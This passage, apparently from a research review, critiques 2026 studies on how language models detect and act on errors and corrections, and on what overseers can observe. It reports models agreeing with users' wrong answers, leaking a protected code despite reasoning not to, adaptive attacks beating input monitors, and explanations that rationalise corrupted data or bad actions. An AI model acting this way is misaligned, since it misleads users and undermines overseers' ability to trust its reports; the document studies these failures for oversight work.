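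Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and attribute it to an internal ability to detect errors. They consider two other explanations: the models may have memorised the answers, or they may ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again. The table shows how often a right answer followed wrong reasoning on GSM8K when they changed the test:

| Version of the test | Qwen3-4B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
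|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| New numbers, names and settings | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Final answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning stops right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

The second row is good evidence against memorisation, because the models can't have memorised answers to problems that GPT-5 had just rewritten.

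The controls meant to stop a model from solving the problem again are much weaker. Even with the question hidden, a model can solve the problem from the faulty reasoning, which still includes the facts that Janet eats three eggs and uses four for muffins. The prescribed opening doesn't prevent this either. In the paper's example, R1-32B writes "Based on my thinking above" and then adds 3 and 4 again. The last row also fits the explanation that models solve the problem again, because Qwen3-4B recovered four times as often when it had no chance to build on the error.

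In these examples, the correction is visible. The model redoes the sum correctly in its final answer, which it could do without having detected an error. Requiring only a number as the final answer would be a better test, because the model would have no room to redo the calculation.

### The critique vector

To find an internal signal of error detection, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. Both runs ended in the right answer, but only one contained a planted error and wrong reasoning. They averaged the model's states over the tokens of the final answer and took the mean difference at each layer:

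$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\bar{h}_\ell^{\text{error}}(q) - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{no error}}(q)\right)$$

In Qwen3-4B, the logit lens links the critique vector $v_\ell$ to tokens such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". In R1-32B, the top tokens include "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". These readings come from later layers than the ones used for steering, so they don't directly show what the steering vectors contain.

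Adding the vector made all four models slightly better at judging other solutions. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first faulty step in a mathematical solution, and by 1.3 to 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy on both. The effect was larger on word problems with planted errors, where adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90% and subtracting it cut accuracy to just above 50%. Results were less consistent on unaltered problems. R1-14B gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 but lost 1.0 on GSM8K.

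As a control, the researchers added the input embedding of the word "wrong", which had no consistent effect. This control is weak because an embedding can be much shorter than a difference between states in later layers, and adding a short vector would have little effect whatever its direction.

The vector might also represent faulty text in the context rather than the detection of an error, because the two runs differ in the planted mistake, the wrong conclusion and the contradiction between that conclusion and the final answer. The phrase "But actually" would suit a passage that contradicts the one before it, whether or not the model had detected an error.

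The paper tests this possibility with a probe that distinguishes the two kinds of run. When the researchers applied it to runs in which the model never recovered and gave a wrong final answer, it still classified 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with at least 98% of the runs that did recover. They treat 64% to 68% as close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a probe that detected only recovery should have classified almost none of the failed runs as recovered, so this one seems to respond partly to the faulty text.

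A second probe, trained to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Both groups contained planted errors, so the probe must have used something other than the presence of an error. The states came from the final answers, which were right in one group and wrong in the other, so the probe could have detected the rewritten sum or the conflict with the earlier reasoning. Showing that detection causes the repair would require finding the signal before the model starts its final answer.

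The steering results suggest that the vector is related to checking, but they don't show that it produces the right answer in the egg problem.

### Moral self-correction

Models can also revise a reply when told to make it less harmful, without outside feedback on what was wrong. In 2024, Liu and colleagues argued that this moral self-correction is superficial and that models take shortcuts to more moral-looking text. Another paper by Liu and colleagues that year attributed the effect to lower uncertainty and the activation of relevant concepts. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead explained it as a kind of steering by the prompt itself.

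They tested six models with 2.6 to about 7 billion parameters. Each model completed a sentence, then received an instruction to revise its completion so that it was "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". One round lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average toxicity score from 0.57 to 0.19, and three more rounds lowered it only to 0.15. The researchers measured how the revision changed the model's states,

$$s_\ell = \bar{x}_\ell(\text{revised reply}) - \bar{x}_\ell(\text{first reply})$$

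and compared this shift with an ordinary steering vector, the average difference between non-toxic and toxic text. The two pointed in similar directions, even when the steering vector came from an unrelated dataset. An instruction to be more concise produced a smaller similarity.

That similarity alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. The shift is measured between two pieces of text, and the second is less toxic, so its states should look more like those of non-toxic text however the model produced it. Injecting the shift is more informative. When Lee and colleagues added it to six models without instructing them to revise, toxicity fell more in every model than it did with the instruction. The comparison somewhat favours the injection, because they report its strongest effect across the layers and strengths they tried.

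The experiment also worked in reverse. An instruction to be toxic raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.02 to 0.78, and an instruction to violate social norms had a similarly strong effect on stories. The same kind of shift therefore occurs whether the revision makes the text better or worse, which is compatible with the claim that moral self-correction is superficial. A model can comply by writing in the style the prompt names without identifying a fault in the old text, although this would not be enough to find an arithmetic error.

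### Recovering from steering

A model may also have to correct itself while the cause of its error is still present. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain simple tasks and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The paper calls this endogenous steering resistance.

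The models tested rarely restarted a steered answer openly. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 7.4% of steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. No restarts occurred in 7,892 answers without steering. Instructing Llama to stop and return to the topic if it went off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

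To find the components involved, the researchers compared matched questions and answers with shuffled ones, in which each answer belonged to a different question. They identified 26 sparse autoencoder features. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not lower it. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. About half the features were more active on mismatched answers and half on matched ones, so they don't form a simple detector of off-topic text.

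The model seems to detect an off-topic answer mainly by reading what it has written. When an unsteered model received the start of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct course in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about 50% of them. Detection therefore doesn't require a disturbance in the activations, and steering appears to make it harder.

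The model's recovery after the restart is harder to explain. The model might stay on topic simply because its recent text is on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length. The model's own corrected text improved on the baseline 2.1 times as much as its continuation of that opening did, so recent text accounts for roughly half of the recovery. The source of the rest is unknown.

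Training on examples of self-correction made Llama-3.1-8B restart more often here but no more successfully, which differs from the result in Tsui's experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. Redoing the sum corrects a planted arithmetic error, but steering continues to affect every token of the second attempt.

### Detection and repair at different layers

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, built a system that watches for errors inside the network and intervenes when it finds one. At each token, it compares the current state in one layer with the state at the previous token:

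$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot h_{t-1}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

If $c_t$ falls below −0.6, the state has nearly reversed direction. If the layer's prediction of the next token is also very uncertain, the system discards the latest token, adds a steering vector and generates the token again. The vectors come from differences between the model's states on failed attempts and its states while processing the correct solutions. Applied at layer 16, the system raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 28.8% to 44.0%. Asking the model to check its own steps and write out corrections lowered accuracy to 19.8%.

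Over 200 problems, the lowest value of $c_t$ predicted wrong final answers best at layer 14, where its AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.652 at layer 16. Yet when the whole system ran at layer 14, accuracy was only 29.2%, almost the same as with no intervention. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the best layer for detecting an error differs from the best layer for correcting it.

The comparison between layers 14 and 16 was uneven because the steering vectors were calibrated at layer 16 and may have been unsuitable for layer 14. The full test was run at only these two layers, in one model. The detection score measures how well a reversal predicts a wrong final answer, not how well it identifies the step where the reasoning failed. The system goes back only one token, so it can't erase a mistake from several lines earlier.

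Phan and colleagues' results give the idea only mixed support. The layer where their probe worked best was also the best layer for steering in Qwen3-4B and R1-14B, but in R1-8B the probe worked best at layer 31 and steering at layer 13. Their probes were almost perfect at most depths, so small differences between layers mean little. A fairer test of Gupta and Kumar's claim would calibrate new steering vectors for every layer, then vary the detection layer and the repair layer independently. If detecting at layer 14 and repairing at layer 16 worked better than doing both at layer 14 or both at layer 16, that would be stronger evidence that the two functions are separate.

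## When a correction is represented but not acted on

A model could encode that its answer is wrong, or even which answer is right, and still repeat the mistake. Several papers report such a gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model does. Few of them tested corrections, and most leave out at least one of the steps needed to establish that a model represented a correction but failed to act on it.

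### The standard for an acting failure

Suppose the model answers (A) again after the user has written "The answer is (B)." Three findings together would establish an acting failure:

- A probe finds "the answer is B" in the failed run.
- The model can use this state in other circumstances. In a run where the correction succeeded, changing the state to "the answer is C" changes the answer.
- The same edit has no effect on the answer in the failed run.

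The test on a successful run matters because the edit itself can fail. For example, it may point in the wrong direction, or other components may compensate for it.

Measuring logits also helps show whether the state still affects the output in the failed run. Suppose the edit lowers the logit of "B" by 5 in the successful run. If it lowers that logit by only 0.1 in the failed run, the output of the failed run barely depends on the state. If it lowers the logit by 5 in the failed run too, the state still supports "B", but other components support "A" more strongly. The model answers (A) in either case, but removing the old "(A)" from the conversation could help only if the state still has some influence.

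A successful probe is not enough to show that a model computes what the probe predicts, because the probe learns from labelled examples and may compute the answer itself. A probe trained to predict which sums a model will get wrong could just learn to recognise long sums. Its success would show that the activations contain the length of the sum, but not that the model has any estimate of its own ability.

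Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested representation and use separately in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. Their models saw which of three flights a user preferred in each of several rounds, and had to infer how much the user cared about features such as price and duration. One copy of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which draws the best conclusion from the choices seen so far, and another learned from the user's true choices. The Bayesian-trained copy matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the other copy did so 69% of the time.

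Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both copies but found almost nothing in the original model, so the probes probably weren't inferring the preferences on their own. The researchers then fed each copy's decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's decision rule. The Bayesian-trained copy recommended flights about as well as its beliefs allowed, whereas the other copy's beliefs contained information that its recommendations didn't use. Patching in beliefs from the Bayesian-trained copy improved the other copy's recommendations, but they remained worse than the Bayesian-trained copy's, so poorer beliefs explain only part of its errors and the rest came from using those beliefs less well.

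### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each of 400 patient messages contained a clinical hazard. Physicians had identified hazards in 144 of them. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its replies. The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

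AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless messages across all alarm thresholds, while the 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards caught at one threshold. A model that ranked every hazard above every harmless message but flagged only the top 65 would have an AUROC of 100% and a sensitivity of 45.1%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the messages correctly and the model 70.3%, a gap of 26 points.

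Even this gap probably overstates how much information the model failed to use. A reply counted as catching a hazard only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". But the prompt presented each message as coming from a care coordinator, so the model often gave its advice in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined list raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%.

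The probe may also have relied on something easier to detect than hazard, such as the source of each message. It read an average over all the prompt's tokens, and its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, where the network has done little processing. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient records. A classifier that predicted hazard from a message's source alone would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of about 83%.

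Basu and colleagues tried four ways of turning the internal information into better replies:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B, a model with built-in medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising 20 sparse autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 22 towards its average state in successful detections | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
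| The same kind of shift at layer 23, at twice the strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The table gives the best result for each method. Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 of 85 errors, more than suppressing the hazard concepts did, and lost 29 of 47 correct detections, which was slightly more. The paper treats the last two interventions as different methods, activation patching and truthfulness steering, but both add the average difference between caught and missed hazards to the last token's state. Neither had a net benefit at low strength.

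Refining the parser's list reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors that the researchers tried to repair may have been acceptable replies in words that the original list didn't include. The steering direction came from comparing replies sorted by that original list, so it may partly encode a preference for phrases such as "call your doctor".

The study therefore doesn't establish that the model failed to act on information it represented. Poor steering results would be evidence of that only if the same edits had first changed the model's judgement in cases where it was using the information. A first step would be to edit the hazard state in messages the model had flagged correctly and check whether it stopped flagging them.

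### Agents that choose badly with good information

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked.

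The researchers measured how far each move fell short of the best move given what the probes could read:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the probes' estimate of the current situation $s$, $a$ is the chosen move, $T$ is the situation it leads to, and $g$ is the value the model seems to assign to that situation, inferred from its other moves. $R$ is zero when the model makes the best move by its own apparent values. $R$ averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning, although the probes decoded the agent's location less accurately after reasoning. Better moves therefore didn't require the grid to be decoded more accurately.

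But $R$ depends on an uncertain estimate of the model's values. In held-out situations, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning but only 29.2% of those made without it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap could come from errors in the estimate.

Okcu and colleagues combined one situation with reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the situation. Adding a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct could also redirect the model. This always worked when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and worked 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

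Editing hidden states had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Swapping the full state of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

The comparison favours the text edits because a changed sentence affects every layer and can influence all later tokens, whereas the swap left the rest of the original reasoning in place for attention heads to read. The researchers also chose those 12 tokens because a probe could read how decisive the model was there, which is not the same as which move it preferred. They acknowledge that the weak effects don't show that the model leaves the information unused. The added sentence is the more useful result for corrections because it shows that a plain statement within the reasoning can override a fairly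 strong preference.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in repeated two-action games. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from past rounds. A probe could estimate these probabilities from the model's activations, and always playing the best response to that estimate would have raised the model's expected payoff in about 95% of games.

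However, the opponent's probabilities are close to the share of past rounds in which it chose each action. A linear predictor given the raw history did almost as well as the probe at predicting them, so the probe may have read little more than a count. In some games, one action is better whatever the opponent does, so the model doesn't need any belief about its opponent. Choosing the other action in those games is a mistake, but not a failure to act on such a belief. In the paper's sample prompt, action B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A only 4.2 or 4.4, yet the model chose A in at least two past rounds. If the payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all games have an action that is always better.

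Sobotka and colleagues also put the decoded beliefs into the prompt, which changed the models' choices considerably but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. The models may have had trouble working out which action a belief favoured, since stating the belief should have helped if the only problem had been that it wasn't available when they chose. Steering the same beliefs inside the network moved choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the beliefs had some causal influence.

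### Judging that a tool is needed and calling it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models call a tool when they need one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. They then gave four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with a calculator or a search tool available. The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed the tool and 31% of those where it didn't.

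The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both probes were often accurate, particularly on arithmetic. In the late layers, at the last token before the reply, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. In most of the wrong decisions, the necessity probe was right but the model didn't act accordingly. The researchers interpret this as a failure to turn knowledge into action.

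The perpendicular directions partly reflect the behaviour itself, because probes for two weakly related labels tend to point in different directions. The attribution has a similar problem, because the necessity probe was trained on the true labels. It is therefore likely to be right more often than the model's decisions, and the analysis counts its correct predictions as the model's own knowledge. In arithmetic, the probe could do well by detecting long or complicated expressions.

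Cheng and colleagues intervened on the direction for calling a tool, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model, the task and the type of error. They did not steer along the necessity direction, arguing that a model's internal judgement has no observable output. But testing for a failure to act requires observing only the tool calls. The case for such a failure would be much stronger if adding the necessity direction made the model call the tool on questions it usually handled well, but not on those where it had wrongly skipped the tool.

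In another experiment, they asked the models to state whether a tool was necessary before answering. The models' later actions matched their statements at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, but the statements were poor judgements. Llama-3.1-8B said that it needed no search tool for any of the 817 factual questions, and then never used one. This suggests a different diagnosis. The information that the probe found may not have been in a form the models could use, which would make this a representing failure.

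The researchers also used the necessity probe to control the tool, forcing a call when it predicted a need and blocking one when it didn't. Wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on the factual questions. An outside controller can therefore use the signal, but this doesn't show that the model itself can, because the method bypasses whatever connection the model lacks between the signal and its decision to call the tool.

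### Whether models register that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) claims most directly that sycophantic models represent the user's error but fail to act on it. According to the paper, the model detects the error through the same attention heads it uses to judge any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

Pandey compared two tasks. In one, a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. The importance of each head is the size of the difference in what it writes for wrong and right answers,

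$$w = \left\lVert W_O\left(\bar{v}^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}^{\,\text{right}}\right)\right\rVert$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average content that the head collects and $W_O$ the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 top-ranked heads were the same for both tasks, when chance would give about one. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the median overlap was 67%.

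Path patching, which tests the connections between components, produced almost the same pattern of effects in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.993 in Gemma-2-2B. Patching heads one at a time gave more mixed results. In two small models, 10 or 11 of the top 15 heads overlapped, but only 3 did in Llama-3.1-8B.

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads evidently help the model resist wrong opinions. But the claim concerns cases where the model agreed, and silencing the heads mainly shows what they were doing when it didn't. It doesn't establish whether they were also signalling an error in the 28% of cases where Gemma already agreed.

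Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion in the test, yet its heads still responded differently to right and wrong opinions, since 25 of its top 34 heads were shared between the tasks. Silencing the shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the result in Gemma. Its accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 50% before and after, no better than guessing if half the statements were true. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in larger models.

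Chen and colleagues object to how Pandey selected the heads. Both versions of the sycophancy prompt contain a user's opinion, so a head that responds equally to any opinion cancels out in the subtraction, leaving only the difference in whether the opinion is true. The true-or-false task makes the same contrast, so heads that track truth would rank highly in both tasks even if they had no part in producing agreement. Chen and colleagues found their opinion heads by comparing prompts with and without an opinion.

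The objection is compatible with part of Pandey's claim, since a model needs some way to track truth to register that the user is wrong. But it weakens the further conclusion that the heads that detect the error also drive the agreement. Pandey's own test on matters of taste, where no answer is true, fits the objection. Some of the same heads ranked highly in that test, but they wrote in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors, and silencing them had small effects that differed in sign between models.

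A researcher could test the claim directly by comparing the questions on which the model agreed with those on which it resisted. If the error signal were equally strong in both groups, and strengthening it made no difference where the model had agreed, something later in the model would be overriding it. If the signal were weaker where the model had agreed, the failure would be at least partly in detecting the error.

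### Failures in written reasoning

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for failures in what models write before they answer. The models had to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a system instruction from the operator outranks a later request from the user. Kariyappa and Suh sort violations into three types:

- In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
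- In a resolution failure, it mentions the instructions but decides wrongly which ones to follow.
- In a realisation failure, it reaches the right decision and the final response violates it.

The researchers placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the conflicting instructions, and a judge model assigned each violation to the first stage that failed. On rules about formatting and wording, Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly at resolution when the instructions were close together and mostly at identification when they were far apart. Gemma-4-31B also shifted towards identification failures as the gap grew, though it broke fewer rules. On safety tasks, such as keeping a code secret, Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly at resolution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly at realisation, while Gemma rarely failed.

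The boundary between identification and resolution failures is unclear. Under the paper's definitions, a missed conflict between two instructions is a resolution failure, but under its scoring procedure it is an identification failure. Realisation failures don't have this problem, because both the definitions and the scoring procedure require the reasoning to have resolved the conflict correctly.

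In one case, a model had a system instruction to keep the code "noragrets" out of its response. When a user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions, the model noted in its reasoning that the response must not contain the code, then wrote pseudocode that included "noragrets".

Kariyappa and Suh tried two repairs in which the model checks itself. An input monitor looks for a conflict while the model starts its answer, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. An output monitor reviews the finished draft and, if necessary, has the model revise it with feedback on what to change. The output monitor reduced violations of the formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On safety tasks, Claude's monitors often approved refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

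Attacks that adapted to the model's responses were harder to stop. The input monitor cut their success rate by 56% for Gemma, 45% for GPT-5.3, and less for Claude. The monitor had detected the conflict in almost all of the attacks that still succeeded. In those cases the model violated the instruction despite an explicit warning, which makes this one of the closest cases here to an ignored correction.

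Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations, but a realisation failure in the text, where the reasoning states the correct decision and the final response doesn't follow it, isn't necessarily an acting failure in the network. Once the decision is written down, it is part of the context, and the model still has to read it when generating the final response, so a reading or representing failure can occur at that step.

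An instruction missing from the reasoning may still be present in the activations. Okcu and colleagues stopped their grid-world agent at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. They found that the text can lag well behind the network's preference, which typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent stated its choice explicitly, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. A judge that reads only the text could therefore place a failure too late, at the point where the model explains a choice it had already made.

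An experiment on the secret-code example could combine the two kinds of evidence. The experimenter could take a run in which the model kept the secret and edit the sentence in its reasoning so that it allowed the code to appear. Editing a run in which the model was already going to reveal the code wouldn't change much. If the edit makes the model reveal the code, the final response can depend on that sentence. The experimenter could then patch the states at the sentence from the successful run into the failed one, followed by the attention from the response to the sentence. This could show whether the decision was missing inside the network, was present but not read when the model wrote the response, or was read but had no effect.

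## What this means for monitoring and oversight

People who correct a model in ordinary use can rarely edit its reasoning or patch its activations, so they have to judge from its reply whether the correction took effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An ignored correction can be harder to notice than the original mistake, because the new reply appears to deal with that mistake.

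### What an overseer can observe

Oversight by correction runs in a loop. The model produces an output, a person or another system reviews it and writes a correction, the model revises its output, and someone checks the revision. What the overseer can observe at each step depends on their access to the model:

| Step | Text only | Token probabilities as well | Activations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
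| Output | The answer and any visible reasoning | How strongly the model preferred this answer to others | Whether a probe finds signs of an error |
| Review | The verdict and the reasons given for it | How firm the verdict was, if a model gave it | Which parts of the output affected a model's verdict |
| Correction | The words that entered the context | How far they moved the old and new answers | Whether they changed the state at the answer position |
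| Revised output | What changed and what didn't | Whether the old answer is still a close second | Whether the model represents the fault or the new answer |
| Check | Whether the fault is gone and everything else still works | How likely another attempt is to bring the fault back | Whether the repair depended on the correction |

Suppose a model answers (A), the user writes "The answer is (B)," and the model answers (A) again. The text is the same whether the correction raised the probability of "B" from 5% to 45% or only to 6%. An overseer with access to the token probabilities can see that the correction had a large effect in the first case and almost none in the second.

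*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) compares all three levels of access. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the writers of online anecdotes were in the wrong, with and without a hint from the user. The monitoring task was to identify which answers that matched the hint would have been different without it. Asking the model itself gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80. Using the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers gave 0.92 to 0.96, since a model that only narrowly chose the hinted answer would often have chosen the other one without the hint. Monitors trained on the model's activations reached 0.96 to 0.98.

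Most of the improvement therefore came with token probabilities. Their AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on anecdotes where a light paraphrase changed whether the hint mattered than on the rest, and the activation monitors outperformed them on those anecdotes. The experiment left out every case where the model rejected the hint, so it doesn't show how well any of these methods would detect an ignored correction.

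### Matching the remedy to the failure

To check for a reading failure, the overseer can change a detail in the correction, such as "(B)" to "(C)", and compare the token probabilities. If they barely change, the information may not be reaching the answer. The overseer can then make the correction easier to read by placing it near where the model will answer, restating the question and options after it, and cutting irrelevant text.

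An overseer can check for a representing failure by asking the model, before it revises anything, which claim the correction rejects and what has to change. Qwen3 Coder Flash would have failed this check when it dismissed the mismatched function name as a copy-paste error in the task. An overseer with access to activations could use a probe to look for the same information. The remedy is a more explicit correction that names the faulty step, gives the replacement and supplies the evidence. The overseer can go further and edit the faulty passage directly.

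The model has probably registered the correction but failed to act on it when it restates the correction accurately and then repeats the error, or when the correction makes the new answer much more probable, but still less probable than the old one. The overseer can make the old answer less probable, for example by removing the failed call from the transcript, or enforce the correction from outside the model. Software can block an exact repeat, and a separate monitor can send back a draft that still contains the error, but neither ensures that the next attempt is right.

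A successful remedy doesn't necessarily confirm the diagnosis, since making a correction easier to read may also fix what looks like a failure to act on it. An overseer who only needs a correct answer can try the easiest remedy first, but a developer deciding what to retrain needs the internal tests.

### Why the written reply is weak evidence

An apology doesn't show that a model used the correction, as OLMo-2's replies illustrated. A model can also repair its answer without acknowledging the error, which is called hidden self-correction. An overseer who counts acknowledgements will therefore count some unrepaired answers as repaired and miss some actual repairs.

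Longer reasoning gives the overseer more to check, but it can also make a bad answer look well supported. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 6,000 questions, some with right answers and some on matters of opinion. Each question came in a neutral version and in versions with a suggested answer from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The suggested answer was never the right one and always differed from the model's answer to the neutral version.

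Reasoning step by step usually made the models less likely to adopt the suggestion. The professor's suggestion changed 83.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's initially correct answers when the model replied directly, and 20.7% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the figure rose from 16.0% to 25.1% with reasoning.

When reasoning led a model to the suggested answer, it often contained calculation errors, invented facts or contradictions that supported that answer. On matters of opinion, it tended to leave out the other side. But the reasoning hardly differed from the neutral versions in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or sentiment, so an overseer would have to check the individual steps to find these problems.

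Feng and colleagues also applied the tuned lens to three open models at ten points in their reasoning and measured

$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(\text{neutral answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{suggested answer})$$

A negative value means the model leans towards the suggestion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last layer already leaned that way before the model had written anything. This did not settle the answer, because the preference could still change during the reasoning. When the preference moved back towards the neutral answer, the text rarely included an explicit correction.

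The researchers grouped these runs by their final answers, which largely determines where each curve ends. When the preference changed is more informative, though the tuned lens shows this only approximately. The suggestions also came before the model's first answer, so the study shows how reasoning can mask outside influence but does not measure how often it masks an ignored correction.

Explanations from a second model can also fail. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) audited explanations of an agent that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation. At each step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action. For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts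 to every reading, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations flagged a problem. At the last step, GPT-4o described the false reading as a routine rise in demand.

This is good evidence that models can write fluent explanations of corrupted data, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have noticed the corruption. The agent's average error was about 400 megawatts even without the attack, and the models had no second source of readings. Their prompt also told them to focus on practical implications and "not the math". The researchers tested only one size of error, and did not test whether a simple statistical detector or a prompt asking for anomalies would have caught the corruption.

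In another test, the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, and each of the three models justified that choice in 80% to 95% of 20 cases. The prompt asked them to explain why the agent had chosen the action, which presupposes a good reason. An overseer who asks "How did you fix the error?" makes the same mistake by assuming that the model fixed it. Asking the model to quote the corrected passage is safer, because the overseer can compare the quotation with the work.

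### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it might seem to avoid these problems. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe that detects an error can also predict the damage the error causes. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced one of the assistant's earlier answers with a wrong value, and let the model continue. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran one of them both with and without its reasoning mode.

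The probes distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups. Among the corrupted contexts, they predicted whether the corruption had spoiled the final answer with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Asking the models for a confidence score didn't help either. Almost all the models' scores were very low or very high, and wrong answers were about equally common with both.

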